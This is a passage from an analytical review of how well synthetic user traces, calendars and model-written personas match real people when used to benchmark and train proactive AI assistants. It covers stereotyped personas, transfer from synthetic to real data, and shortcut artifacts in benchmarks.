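| Real days, for comparison | 26.7 in total | 0.097 |
| Name and pronouns only | 13.0 fewer | 0.058 |
| Persona written by the person | 10.8 fewer | 0.043 |
| Persona with habits inferred from the recordings | 15.0 fewer | 0.064 |
| Persona and two real days as examples | 13.4 fewer | 0.044 |
| Persona and statistics | 38.0 more | 0.018 |
| Persona with inferred habits and statistics | 32.3 more | 0.026 |

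The last column is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of days, so higher values mean more varied days.

Without the statistics, the simulated workers changed activity only about half as often as the real ones. They presumably stayed at the computer until they finished a task, while real people stopped to answer the phone or talk to a colleague. This fits the simulated coding traces, which had no detours.

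With the statistics, the divergence between real and simulated use of time fell from about 0.2 to 0.01, and the order of activities became more realistic. But the simulated workers now changed activity about 60 times a day, more than twice as often as the real ones. One possible reason is that the simulator chose each activity based only on the current one and the time of day. A person who has just returned from a coffee break is unlikely to take another one ten minutes later, but the simulator did not take earlier breaks into account.

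All six methods produced too little variation from day to day, and the statistics made this worse. The simulator probably drew every day from the same averages, so each day resembled the person's typical day. Real people have days full of meetings and days when they hardly leave their desks. Some of the good results are also less convincing because the statistics came from the same recordings that Cheng and colleagues used for the comparison. The study covered only five people in one office, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

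Simulated users can also respond too often. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared how often real and simulated users reacted positively to online content and services. Real users did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated their engagement by 40–60%. Most notifications on a real phone get no response, so a synthetic user who opens most of them would make an assistant's suggestions look more welcome than they are.

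Like the simulated journeys in Paris and Shanghai, synthetic activity is therefore too tidy in some respects and too erratic in others.

### Are synthetic calendars too tidy?

Invented calendars may also be too tidy. A language model might write meetings that all start at round times, never overlap and always take place, and might leave out the old entries that people forget to delete.

Real calendars are messy. *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling* (2018) used Google Calendar data collected between 2015 and 2018. The raw data contained overlapping events, empty titles, and entries that other apps had created automatically, such as phone calls, weather reports and body weight. Most events marked as all-day were ordinary appointments whose start time the user had omitted. The researchers removed these entries and kept only one event from each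 overlap, but many remaining titles were personal abbreviations that they couldn't interpret.

Real calendars can also be wrong about what happens. *The calendar as a sensor*, a field study by Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues, found that shared office calendars represented real events poorly because genuine events were hidden among many other entries. An assistant that treats every entry as a fact would remind people about meetings that nobody plans to attend.

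The instructions for making synthetic calendars suggest that many of these problems will be missing:

- *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), a test of planning, adds random 30-minute meetings to each person's day until a set number of hours is full, and then merges consecutive meetings into one block.
- *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark for proactive problem solving, has a language model write ordinary meetings as distractions. The prompt asks for professional titles, realistic lengths and detailed agendas, spread over different days and times. It does not mention overlaps, cancellations or out-of-date entries.
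- *PEARL* (2026) uses scripts to fill a year-long calendar without any conflicts, and then adds overlapping events on purpose. People check the results and remove implausible cases.
- *OSynth* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write weekly plans for an invented workplace and turn them into meetings, emails and documents. The model receives a running record of decisions and unfinished tasks so that everything stays consistent.

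Adding conflicts to an otherwise consistent workplace lets a researcher know where the conflicts are and check the assistant's answers, but it can also make the test easier. If a calendar has no overlaps except the ones the researcher added, the assistant should act on every overlap. In a real calendar, someone may accept two meetings at the same time and choose between them that day, or keep a colleague's appointment visible as a reminder. The assistant then has to work out whether an overlap is a problem.

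A prompt's instructions are still only indirect evidence of what the model writes. A model may add a cancelled meeting without being asked, and a prompt that requests "realistic" events may produce some disorder. It is plausible that synthetic calendars are too tidy, but no published study appears to have compared them with real ones for round start times, overlaps, cancellations or out-of-date entries.

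Round start times for meetings are probably the weakest evidence that a trace is synthetic. People usually schedule meetings on the hour or half-hour, and calendar apps encourage this by offering fixed slots, so a real calendar full of round times would not be unusual. Round times would be much more suspicious in a record of when someone unlocked their phone.

Comparing synthetic calendars with real ones would not be difficult. *50+ Metrics for Calendar Mining* (2016) defines more than 50 measures for calendar data and supplies database queries for calculating them. Finding real calendars that nobody has cleaned would be harder. Removing overlaps, blank titles and automatic entries from real data, as the 2018 study did, leaves a reference almost as tidy as the synthetic calendars it might be used to test.

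## Are the invented users stereotypes?

A persona influences a trace before anyone plants a trigger cue. If the persona describes a student, the model writing the trace will probably give the student a small budget. It may then add habits that fit the budget, such as comparing prices and taking the bus, and records that fit the habits, such as a discount code in the messages and a saved search for cheap rooms. Whoever writes the answer key can then infer the right offer of help from the same persona. An assistant that treats all students as poor will score well, even if it makes little use of the records.

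Many such assumptions are reasonable. Most students have less money than most surgeons, and an assistant that ignored this would give worse advice. But if nearly every invented student is poor, the test cannot show how the assistant would treat a student who isn't.

### Three faults in a persona

| Fault | Example | What to compare with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Invented students pay less rent than real students | The average for the group |
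| Too little variety | The average rent is right, but nearly every student pays about that much | The spread within the group |
| Traits that fit together too neatly | A thrifty student also cycles, cooks at home and buys second-hand clothes | How often the traits occur together |

Neatness, meaning that traits go together more often than they do in real people, is the easiest fault to miss because a dataset can have it even when the share of people with each trait is correct. Suppose that in a group of 100 real people, 50 are thrifty and 50 usually cook at home. Of the 100, 30 have both traits, 30 have neither, and 40 have only one. An invented group has the same number of thrifty people and home cooks, but 50 people have both traits and 50 have neither. An assistant that guesses that a thrifty person cooks at home would be right every time in the invented group, but only 60% of the time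 in the real one.

### PIRA-Bench: one housing search, three users

Chai and colleagues pair each of the 100 screenshot sequences in PIRA-Bench with three user profiles, which gives 300 combinations. The profiles cover preferences and socio-economic status. In some sequences the screens contain everything the assistant needs, as when a chat leads to a meeting that it can schedule. In others, the assistant also needs the profile. In the paper's example, the user is searching for housing, and the assistant has to decide between buying a luxury apartment and renting a budget studio. The paper matches the apartment with a wealthy user and the studio with a student.

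Showing the same screens with different profiles is a good way to isolate the effect of the profile, but it also breaks the usual connection between who people are and what they do. A real student looking for a cheap room would probably set a price limit, and that limit would appear on the screens.

Whether an item like this tests personalisation depends on what the profile contains. These three versions are invented for illustration:

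| Profile | Expected offer | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to rent and can pay up to 700 a month | Rent a studio | Use of a stated fact |
| Student | Rent a studio | An assumption about students |
| Student who has inherited money and wants to buy | Buy an apartment | Whether a stated fact outweighs the assumption |

Chai and colleagues say in one passage that the choice depends on "financial constraints", and in another they describe the user simply as a student. Even a stated fact about the user's wealth doesn't settle the choice, because a rich person moving to a city for six months may well want to rent a studio.

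The scoring method offers little protection against stereotypes. The annotators see the profile when they write the answer key. Their majority vote removes one person's odd guess, but it can keep a stereotype that several of them share. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also receives the profile and checks that each suggestion fits the user's preferences and socio-economic position.

Human evaluators given the same screens and profiles reached an F1 of 93.89%, compared with 56.58% for the best model. The human score shows that people largely agree on what a user with a given profile would want. They could agree because the evidence is clear or because they make the same assumptions.

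Irrelevant screens probably caused the models more difficulty than the profiles did. When Chai and colleagues removed those screens, GPT-5.2's precision rose from 50.52% to 92.23%, meaning that few of its remaining suggestions conflicted with the answer key. The paper gives no separate score for the items that depend on a profile and no results with the profiles removed, so readers cannot tell how much the profiles contributed.

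The design of *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) can distinguish an assistant's stereotypes from its knowledge of the user. A language model wrote 72 personas, each built around an occupation and labelled stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral. Every persona has 15 attributes, including diet, pets and exercise habits, but the user reveals only the occupation and one or two others. An assistant that guesses the rest from the occupation should do well with the stereotypical personas and badly with the counter-stereotypical ones, while an assistant that relies only on what the user has revealed should do equally well with both.

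Counter-stereotypical personas are useful for this comparison but are not a sample of real people. The model is prompted to choose attributes that defy expectations for the occupation, which could produce characters as one-sided as the stereotypes.

### OSWorld-Persona: users defined by the help they want

A benchmark can avoid guesses about jobs and income by describing the user's attitude to help directly. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) does this in OSWorld-Persona, which pairs four personas with screenshots from recordings of 108 long computer tasks from an existing benchmark.

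Kimi-K2.6, a language model, produced the labels in two steps. It first described the screen and the user's likely goal without the persona. It then received the persona and decided whether this user would want help at that moment. The researchers ran this second step three times and kept only the items that got the same label each time. People reviewed the items labelled "yes" and removed any without supporting context. The final dataset has 3,279 labelled moments.

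| Persona | Attitude to help | Moments labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Eager Hands-on | Hands over whole sub-tasks and reviews the results | 78% |
| Automation First | Hands over repetitive work but not trivial actions | 40% |
| Reserved Drafts | Likes drafts to review and edit | 11% |
| Learning-oriented | Prefers explanations and welcomes hints when stuck | 5% |

These personas contain fewer social stereotypes than a profile that says only "student", but they largely determine the correct answers. An assistant that always offered help to the Eager Hands-on user and never to the other three would be right on 815 of the 1,000 test items without using any information from the screen. Its average accuracy across the four personas would be 81%, while the best assistant in the paper's main comparison reached 79%.

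This rule does worse on F1 because it misses every moment when the other three users want help. Its average F1 would be 22.4%, compared with 48.3% for the best adapted assistant. But F1 doesn't solve the problem for the Eager Hands-on user, because always offering that user help would give an F1 of 89.5%, above the best reported result of 86.1%.

Nobody can tell whether the averages are wrong, because no real users with these attitudes labelled the same moments. The 5% and the 78% come from Kimi-K2.6's interpretation of short descriptions. The model gave the Automation First user help only about half as often as the Eager Hands-on user, which is not obvious from the names.

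The consistency check probably also reduces variety. It removes moments when Kimi-K2.6 gave inconsistent answers, and those may be the moments when a real person could reasonably either accept or refuse.

A description of the persona was not enough to reproduce Kimi-K2.6's labels. Qwen3.5-9B reached an F1 of 39.3% when given the same description Kimi-K2.6 had used, but 48.3% after learning from labelled examples without it. The examples may have taught it both what such a user would want and how Kimi-K2.6 interprets the persona.

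Shao and colleagues also describe how their assistant adapted to one of the authors over a week. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the author was filling in a "TODO" but to stay silent when the author was only scrolling. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing missing text, where the author welcomed help, and adding verified material, which the author preferred to do alone. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates that the same user can want a lot of help with one part of a document and none with another, which a fixed persona leaves out.

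### Evidence from model-written personas

PIRA-Bench and OSWorld-Persona have no matching population of real users, so they cannot show how much their personas differ from real people. Studies of generated personas can make that comparison, but the ones below cover demographics and opinions, not what people do on their phones.

#### Wrong averages

*The Personality Trap* (2026) gave language models only the answers to a personality test and asked them to invent the person behind the answers. The average age was between 28 and 32 and differed little between models, but gender varied much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary. Switching to another model could therefore change a benchmark's population considerably, even with the same prompt.

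*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares the race and gender of personas from four models with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. It uses regression, which can distinguish a general shift from an exaggerated stereotype. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three occupations. If the personas' shares are 30%, 60% and 90%, the model overstates the share of women by 10 percentage points in every occupation. If they are 5%, 50% and 95%, the differences between occupations are 1.5 times as large as they should be, but a researcher who checked only the overall share of women would miss this because the average is correct.

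#### More detail, less accurate opinions

The largest experiment comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They generated about one million personas with six open models and compared four levels of detail:

1. Census data supply age, sex, race and state, with no language model involved.
2. A model adds measurable facts, such as education and occupation, chosen from fixed categories.
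3. It adds subjective traits, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
4. It writes a free description of the person, starting from the census data.

A language model then answered questions as each persona. In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections, the census-only personas came closest to the real results. The more detail a model added to the personas, the further left the votes moved. With Llama 3.1 70B as both the writer and the voter, the most detailed personas gave every state to the Democrats in 2024. The shift persisted when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Yi-34B, however, leaned strongly to the right.

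The researchers also used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from real Americans, and found that how closely the personas' answers matched the real ones depended on the type of persona. In a smaller set of 20 questions, detailed personas were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. These 20 questions had no real answers for comparison, so the results show a change in the invented people's preferences but not how large the error is. The choices are also hypothetical, and people may act differently from how they answer a survey.

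The wording of the personas may explain the shift. As the models added detail, the descriptions became more positive. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while words about hardship were absent. If the same happens in device traces, assistant benchmarks would have a serious gap. People with overdue bills, failing relationships or a recent redundancy have records that cheerful personas would not produce, and they may need different help.

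One weakness of the comparison is that a detailed persona is also a longer prompt, and the voting model may respond differently to long prompts whatever they contain. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity, partly controls for this by describing the same 20 people at four levels of detail, each containing everything in the one before. Separating the effect of length from the effect of invented content would also require equally long descriptions of real people.

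#### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures whether a simulated person is a caricature. According to *Shachi* (2025), which reproduces the test, the individuation score measures whether the persona's answers differ from those of a default persona, and the exaggeration score measures how much they amplify features associated with the persona and the topic. A simulated surveyor is a caricature if it mentions maps when discussing breakfast, but mentioning them when discussing work only makes it recognisable as a surveyor.

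One study found that GPT-4's simulations were most prone to caricature when they portrayed political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. The study examined expressed opinions, and newer models may do better. But its result for general topics matters for traces, because most calendar entries and messages are about ordinary things. When a model has nothing specific to write about lunch, it may reuse details from the persona, as in the KnowU-Bench log where a man with a peanut restriction keeps mentioning peanuts.

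The closest evidence on daily behaviour comes from Cheng, Yang and colleagues, who found that simulated office workers' days varied less than those of the real people they represented. But the experiment measured how much each person's days varied, not how much people in the same group differed from one another.

Human reviewers may not notice any of these faults. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) cites earlier research in which people found no significant difference in quality between generated and human-written personas. That finding is weak evidence that the generated personas are realistic, because a stereotype is plausible by definition.

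### Sampling the person before writing the life

One way to correct wrong averages is to take the basic facts from real statistics before a language model writes anything. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws age, occupation, income and other facts from census data, then uses a model to add behaviour and psychology. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with six million invented Americans in more than 560 occupations and demographics aligned to census and labour statistics.

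NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four stages:

1. A program draws scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each score comes from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and becomes a short description.
2. A probabilistic graphical model, which represents how traits depend on one another, draws facts such as age, education, occupation, marital status and location.
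3. A language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. It then summarises different parts of the person's life, including spending, health, travel and food.

The second stage prevents two kinds of error. It keeps groups at roughly their real size, and it avoids impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. But the statistics cover only the facts drawn at that stage. The share of invented people with a particular habit also depends on what the language model assumes about each group:

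share with the habit = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × share of that group with the habit)

Suppose retired people make up 20% of a population and 30% of them use a fitness app, so retired app users are 6% of the population. If the language model gives the app to only 5% of retired people, retired app users fall to 1% of the population, although the number of retired people is still correct.

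Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment directly tests this limitation for opinions. Every persona started with facts sampled from census data, but the model still added its own assumptions later, and the simulated votes moved away from the real results as it added more detail.

NVIDIA tries to limit those assumptions by telling the model to avoid stereotypes, but other instructions may work against this. The attributes must be "internally consistent and logically connected" to the basic facts, which should help prevent contradictions but could also produce traits that fit together too neatly. At the last stage, the model must express cultural heritage through practices and traditions without mentioning it directly. An invented person's family background may therefore reappear as recipes and festivals, whether or not a real person with that background would care about them.

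An example from the same guide shows how an invented user's habits can come mostly from her job. The guide adds a prompt for a description of how the user relates to technology, based on age, occupation, personality and lifestyle. The resulting description is of Megan, a teacher who plans lessons with AI and marks assignments on Sunday evenings. She regularly uses a laptop, a tablet, a phone, Google Classroom, OneNote and ChatGPT. This is believable for a teacher, but a trace based on it might leave out things like banking, games or a group chat with her cousins.

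#### ProactBench

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) uses these personas to test whether an assistant notices needs that a user has implied in conversation. It samples 50 profiles, each describing the person's work, sport, culture, travel and food. One language model plans the conversation, and another writes the user's messages. Both are given the persona, but the assistant gets only the messages.

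This separation protects against stereotypes better than sampling does. The planning model must write the scoring criteria before the assistant answers, using only details the user has already disclosed. In one conversation, a user preparing a design review mentions that the coordinator is away this week. A good answer points out that nobody is responsible for the unfinished coordination work and that the schedule may slip. The assistant can work this out from the message without knowing the user's age, income or background. In PIRA-Bench's housing example, by contrast, the assistant has to use the profile to settle a choice that the screens leave open.

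The persona still influences which problems appear. If the planning model tends to give retired users gardening problems and young users travel problems, the 198 conversations will reflect those stereotypes, even though the scoring criteria for each one are fair.

The small sample also makes accurate population shares less useful. If the 50 profiles are a random sample, a group that makes up 2% of the population has a 36% chance of not appearing at all. When such a group does appear, it will often be represented by only one invented person.

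Harfi and colleagues vary how users communicate by combining six traits, such as being precise, emotional or verbally aggressive. Each trait is either present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and they keep the 24 they consider psychologically coherent. Another model checks that each planned conversation fits its persona. Both filters remove implausible users, but they may also remove some realistic ones, such as a man who is meticulous at work but sends his family confusing messages.

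## Does training on synthetic traces carry over to real users?

Some developers already train assistants on synthetic traces of made-up users. In the pipeline behind *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the simulated apps accept the same inputs and return data in the same format as real ones, which should make it easier for the model to work on a real phone. But a model can handle the format correctly and still have learned incorrect patterns of how people behave.

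Researchers can fine-tune a model on synthetic traces, meaning they train an existing model further on examples of one task, and then test it on records from real users. If the fine-tuning improves the model's results on those records, the training has carried over.

### What a transfer test can show

A model trained on traces that always end with the trigger cue may learn to react to the last line and ignore the rest, which would be useless or harmful on a real computer. If synthetic examples help much less than the same number of real ones, the two kinds of data probably differ in ways that matter for the task. Comparing gap lengths can't establish this, because a difference that is obvious in a graph may not affect how well an assistant performs.

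However, poor transfer doesn't show which difference between the synthetic and real data caused it. The traces could be realistic but have the wrong labels, for example if the generator labels users as wanting help when they would rather be left alone. The mix of tasks could also be wrong, with many clashing meetings in the synthetic data and mostly factual questions in the real data. *SimTrace* (2026), a study of generated user behaviour, describes another possible cause, "granularity mismatch". An activity log may record an event without the individual on-screen steps that produced it, so a generator working from the log has to guess them.

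Good transfer doesn't prove that traces are realistic. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), models learned more from synthetic questions and answers than from the same amount of original data. Those tasks involved question answering and reasoning, where a clearly explained solution can teach more than the original. Device traces have no standard independent of the user, because the right offer of help depends on what the user wants. *SimTrace* therefore measures realism and usefulness for training separately.

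### ProAgentBench: 741 examples of each kind

Tang and colleagues took 741 training examples from their recordings of computer use and generated the same number of synthetic ones. They fine-tuned two models on each set and tested them on real data. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights. The last column shows how often the model chose the right category of help, such as translation or data analysis.

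| Model | Training data | Accuracy on timing | Precision | Recall | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic | 62.1% | 58.3% | 86.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Real | 74.0% | 71.2% | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Synthetic | 54.8% | 52.6% | 92.8% | 36.2% |
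| Qwen3-VL-8B | Real | 63.5% | 60.2% | 89.5% | 41.8% |

Synthetic data improved both models' timing accuracy, but by only a little over a quarter as much as real data did. The researchers also tried LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Real data again led to higher accuracy, with Llama reaching 60.5% after synthetic data and 71.2% after real data, and Qwen reaching 53.2% and 61.8%.

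Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary offers. If half of the test moments called for help, Llama's precision and recall imply that it originally spoke at about 71% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. This fell to 62% after synthetic training and 35% after real training, while recall hardly changed. (The published figures don't fit together perfectly. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 76% after real training, not 74%, but this discrepancy is small compared with the 12-point gap between real and synthetic data.)

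The real examples may have prepared models better for the benchmark's negative cases, which Tang and colleagues chose to resemble moments when people did turn to an AI tool. If the 741 real examples included similar negatives, the models would have been trained on the kind of case used in the test. The paper doesn't say whether the synthetic negatives were equally difficult.

The choice of generator raises a bigger problem. Tang and colleagues say they followed the method of *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), which uses language models to play users with different preferences in an environment called UserVille. In their own comparison of datasets, they mark that paper's dataset as having no long-term context and no record of what users did before asking for help. They don't explain how they adapted the method to produce histories of computer use. If the synthetic examples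 lacked a proper history, the gap shows the value of having one, and a better generator might close much of that gap.

The category results may partly reflect how common each type of task is. If the test has the same mix of tasks as the recordings, a model that always chose "looking up information" would be right about 35% of the time, the same as Llama after synthetic training. Real examples could raise the score just by teaching a model which requests are common.

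### ProCodeBench: three models, four kinds of training

Li, Jia and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model reads a developer's recent actions and describes in its own words what the developer intends to do next. In one example, a developer copies a note about handling failed requests, writes a function that retries them, and opens other files that make requests. The correct answer is that the developer wants to apply the new function in those files. A second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer, and the score is the share of items the first model gets right on its first try.

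The training set has 3,576 real examples. The researchers trained three models on these examples, on their simulated counterparts, or on the simulated ones and then the real ones. All the tests used real data.

| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 2.24% | 1.84% |
| Simulated | 1.97% | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| Real | 5.84% | 4.93% | 3.76% |
| Simulated, then real | 7.63% | 6.52% | 5.21% |

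Training on real data more than doubled every model's success rate, while training on simulated data alone made all three models slightly worse. The harm is less certain than the benefit. The paper reports its main results on 759 items, so Qwen's fall from 2.53% to 1.97% amounts to about four correct answers, which chance could easily produce. The other two models lost about as many, but they learned from the same examples and answered the same items, so their losses aren't independent confirmation.

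The best of these models succeeded on fewer than 8% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 13.57% without any special training. GPT-5.4 reached 6.59% from the actions alone and 35.57% when it could search the developer's code. The right training data helps, but a small model that sees only the actions may be missing most of the information it needs.

The scarcity of cursor selections in the simulated traces may not be why the simulated data transferred so badly. In another experiment in the paper, Claude's score fell by only 0.79 points when the researchers removed selections from the real traces, compared with 9.35 points when they removed edits. Simulated traces contain plenty of edits, so the problem may lie in what the simulated developers edit and why, or in the labels. Experts reviewed the real labels, but the paper describes no such review for the simulated ones. The removal experiment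 is only indirect evidence, because Claude had no special training, and a fine-tuned model might rely on different actions.

### Why did synthetic data help in one study and hurt in the other?

It is easier to improve at judging when to help than at predicting a developer's intention. A model that guesses at random gets about half of the yes-or-no timing questions right, and a rough sense of when people need help will raise its score. A random guess at an intention is almost always wrong, and even a roughly correct answer scores nothing if the judge requires it to have the same meaning as the actual intention.

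This can't be the whole explanation, because synthetic data also improved the content of the help in ProAgentBench. Tang and colleagues scored how close the model's suggestion was in meaning to the user's actual request, with higher scores for closer meanings. Llama's average rose from 0.275 to 0.312 with training on synthetic data, and to 0.385 with training on real data. But a suggestion on the right subject earns partial credit under this scoring. If Li, Jia and colleagues had scored their answers the same way, training on simulated data might have shown a small gain there too.

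The generators were also different, and neither study tested the other's. One of them may simply produce better training data.

Both studies found that real data helped much more than synthetic data. Their results differ only on whether synthetic data alone slightly helped or slightly hurt. With so few correct answers in ProCodeBench, the true effect there could be zero.

### Is simulated data a good preparation for real data?

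The best results in ProCodeBench came from training on simulated data first and real data second. Models trained this way scored 1.45 to 1.79 points higher than with real data alone, or about 11 to 14 more correct answers per model. Li, Jia and colleagues conclude that simulated data cannot replace real data but can help when used before it.

However, models in the two-stage group also received more training, seeing about twice as many examples if the simulated set was as large as the real one. The researchers don't report a control group with the same amount of extra training on real data, so some or all of the gain could come from the additional training. They found that models with simulated training learned faster in the second stage and fitted the real training examples more closely. This could be because the simulated data taught them something useful, or only because they had already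 trained on the same type of task.

Three control groups would help to separate these explanations:

- *More passes over the real data.* If this gave the same gain, the simulated traces would be unnecessary.
- *Simulated traces with shuffled answers.* The model would learn what a list of actions looks like and how to phrase an intention, but not how the two are connected. An equal gain would mean that the format was the useful part.
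- *Real traces from other developers in the first stage.* This would show how much a simulated example is worth compared with another real one.

Simulated data could still help, even though training on it alone gave poor results. A model could learn from simulated traces how to read the eight types of action, but also pick up false expectations about developers. Training on real data could then correct those expectations without the model having to learn the basics again. This would explain all four rows of the table, but so would a combination of chance and extra training.

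### Act2Intention: real phone logs with generated additions

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, on phones. A smartphone manufacturer recorded the activity of 90 people in March and April 2024. Whenever someone switched apps, the recording software asked them to describe briefly what they wanted to do. Having labels from the users themselves is a considerable strength, although people who have to explain every switch may switch less often than usual.

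The researchers extended the recordings as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, writes a persona for each participant based on their recorded intentions.
2. A model uses these personas to invent more people.
3. Given a persona and a situation, a model writes a series of intentions with times and apps, such as searching a shopping app for coffee mugs that cost between $5 and $20.
4. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that can operate a phone, carries out each intention on a simulated Android device, and the system records its taps and the screens.
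5. DeepSeek-R1 infers a persona from the invented intentions, and the pipeline discards any series that doesn't match the original persona closely enough.
6. DeepSeek-R1 checks whether each intention was achieved, and the pipeline discards the failures.

The first filter kept 92.63% of the intentions, and the second kept 87.03% of those that remained. Both filters probably make the traces tidier. Real people sometimes act out of character, and they often open a shopping app and leave without buying anything. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may contain idealised or stereotypical patterns.

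Ten students rated 30 samples from each part of the dataset without knowing which part each sample came from. Their realism ratings fell as the share of generated data increased.

| Persona | Intentions and actions | Number of intentions | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a real person | Recorded | 13,149 | 4.19 |
| Based on a real person | Generated | 17,678 | 3.91 |
| Generated | Generated | 41,684 | 3.55 |

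Yan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each of the dataset's three parts and on all three together, then tested it only on real data. In one task, the model reads descriptions of a user's actions, groups them by intention and describes each intention. Without training, it found 12.14% of the divisions between intentions, and its descriptions had a similarity of 0.24 to the users' own. Training only on the fully generated part, where both the people and their actions are generated, raised these figures to 95.7% and 0.35. This part gave the best divisions of the three, but the similarity of the descriptions fell steadily from the recorded part to the fully generated one. Training on all three parts together gave the best results on both measures, 100% and 0.49.

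Excellent results at dividing the recordings by intention are weak evidence that the synthetic traces are realistic. In the recordings, a new intention begins whenever the user switches apps, and each description of an action starts with the app's name. A model could find almost every division by looking for a new app name, and it could learn this rule from synthetic traces that were unrealistic in every other way. The model's descriptions of the intentions are a better test because they depend on what the person was trying to do. Training only on synthetic traces improved these descriptions, but less than training on recorded data did, even though there was far more synthetic data.

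The combined data also gave the best predictions of what the user would do next, which is closer to a proactive assistant's job. But the combined set was larger than any of its parts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the two-stage training in ProCodeBench. The benchmark also doesn't test the decision about when to make a suggestion, because the prototype shows one when the user wakes the phone.

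Yan and colleagues also tested their models on ten people whose recordings they had kept out of the training data. Training on the combined data improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of the category of the next intention by 16.4 percentage points for users represented in the training data, but by only 6.1 points for the new users. The improvement fell from 6.5 points to 1.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 6.2 to 4.5 for Deepseek-7B. Much of what the models learned was apparently specific to the people in the training data.

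This matters for the other two studies because both split their data by time, so the same people probably appear in the training and test sets. Some of the advantage of real data may come from information about those people's habits, which synthetic traces could not provide and which would not help with a new user. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of training on people who appear in neither training set.

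## Do models exploit the regularities in synthetic traces?

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark by using an artifact instead of the ability under test. Synthetic traces offer many possible artifacts, such as a trigger that always comes last or actions that follow each other at one-second intervals. It is harder to show that assistants take advantage of them. Proof would require three findings:

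- *The artifact predicts the answer.* It appears much more often in cases where help is due than in the others, or the reverse.
- *The model's behaviour depends on it.* When a researcher changes the artifact and nothing else, the model changes its decision.
- *The score falls without it.* The model does worse on a version of the test that lacks the artifact but is otherwise just as hard.

None of the studies of proactive assistants described so far establishes all three. The closest to a full demonstration is an experiment on a different kind of agent, in which researchers planted a shortcut. The other evidence is indirect and consists of scores that a trivial rule could match, higher scores for models on tests they wrote, and low scores on real data.

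### A rule that reads one detail

In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 moments, and the assistant should offer help at 500 of them. The model that wrote the traces often used a missed call from an organisation, such as a school, bank or garage, to show that the user needs help. Such a call appears in 90% of the moments when the assistant should offer help and in 10% of the others.

An assistant that offers help whenever one of these calls appears makes 450 useful offers and 50 useless ones. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%, although it never uses the calendar, the location or the messages. On a phone whose owner needs help at 2% of moments, the same rule makes 18 useful offers and 98 useless ones per 1,000 moments. Precision drops to about 16% and F1 to about 26%.

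This drop alone doesn't prove that the rule is a shortcut. An assistant that understood the user well but had the same two rates, 90% and 10%, would lose just as much precision when needs became rare. If the rule is a shortcut, the rates are also likely to change. Most needs on a real phone arise without a call from an organisation, so the call might appear in only 30% of the moments when help is due. The rule would then make 6 useful offers and 98 useless ones, for a precision of about 6%.

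A researcher can separate the two effects by comparing the assistant's two rates on synthetic and real traces. These rates do not depend on how common needs are, so a large difference in them must have another cause.

### Five tests for shortcuts

The best-known test for shortcuts comes from research on language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) hid the first sentence, which should have made the task impossible, but a simple classifier still chose the right label far more often than chance. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them, such as "nobody" in sentences meant to contradict the first. Human authors can therefore create artifacts too, especially when they write many examples to order.

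Researchers could apply the same idea to device traces, along with four other tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Partial input | Hides every field except one, such as the persona | The model still does well, although that field should not settle the answer |
| Shuffling | Puts the records in random order or exchanges their timestamps | The score stays the same on items that depend on order |
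| Persona swap | Gives the same records to a different user | The offer changes, although the records settle what the user needs |
| Irrelevant records | Adds ordinary records, including some after the trigger | The score falls |
| New generator | Has another model rewrite the records but keeps the facts and the answer | The score falls |

A partial-input test, which gives a model or rule only part of the input, can show that an artifact exists, but not that a model with the full trace relies on it. In OSWorld-Persona, for example, a rule that reads only the persona has a higher average accuracy than the best assistant in the main comparison, so a shortcut is available, but the assistants may not be using it. MemoProBench does better on this test, because models that saw only the video clip and none of the user's history almost never gave the right reminder.

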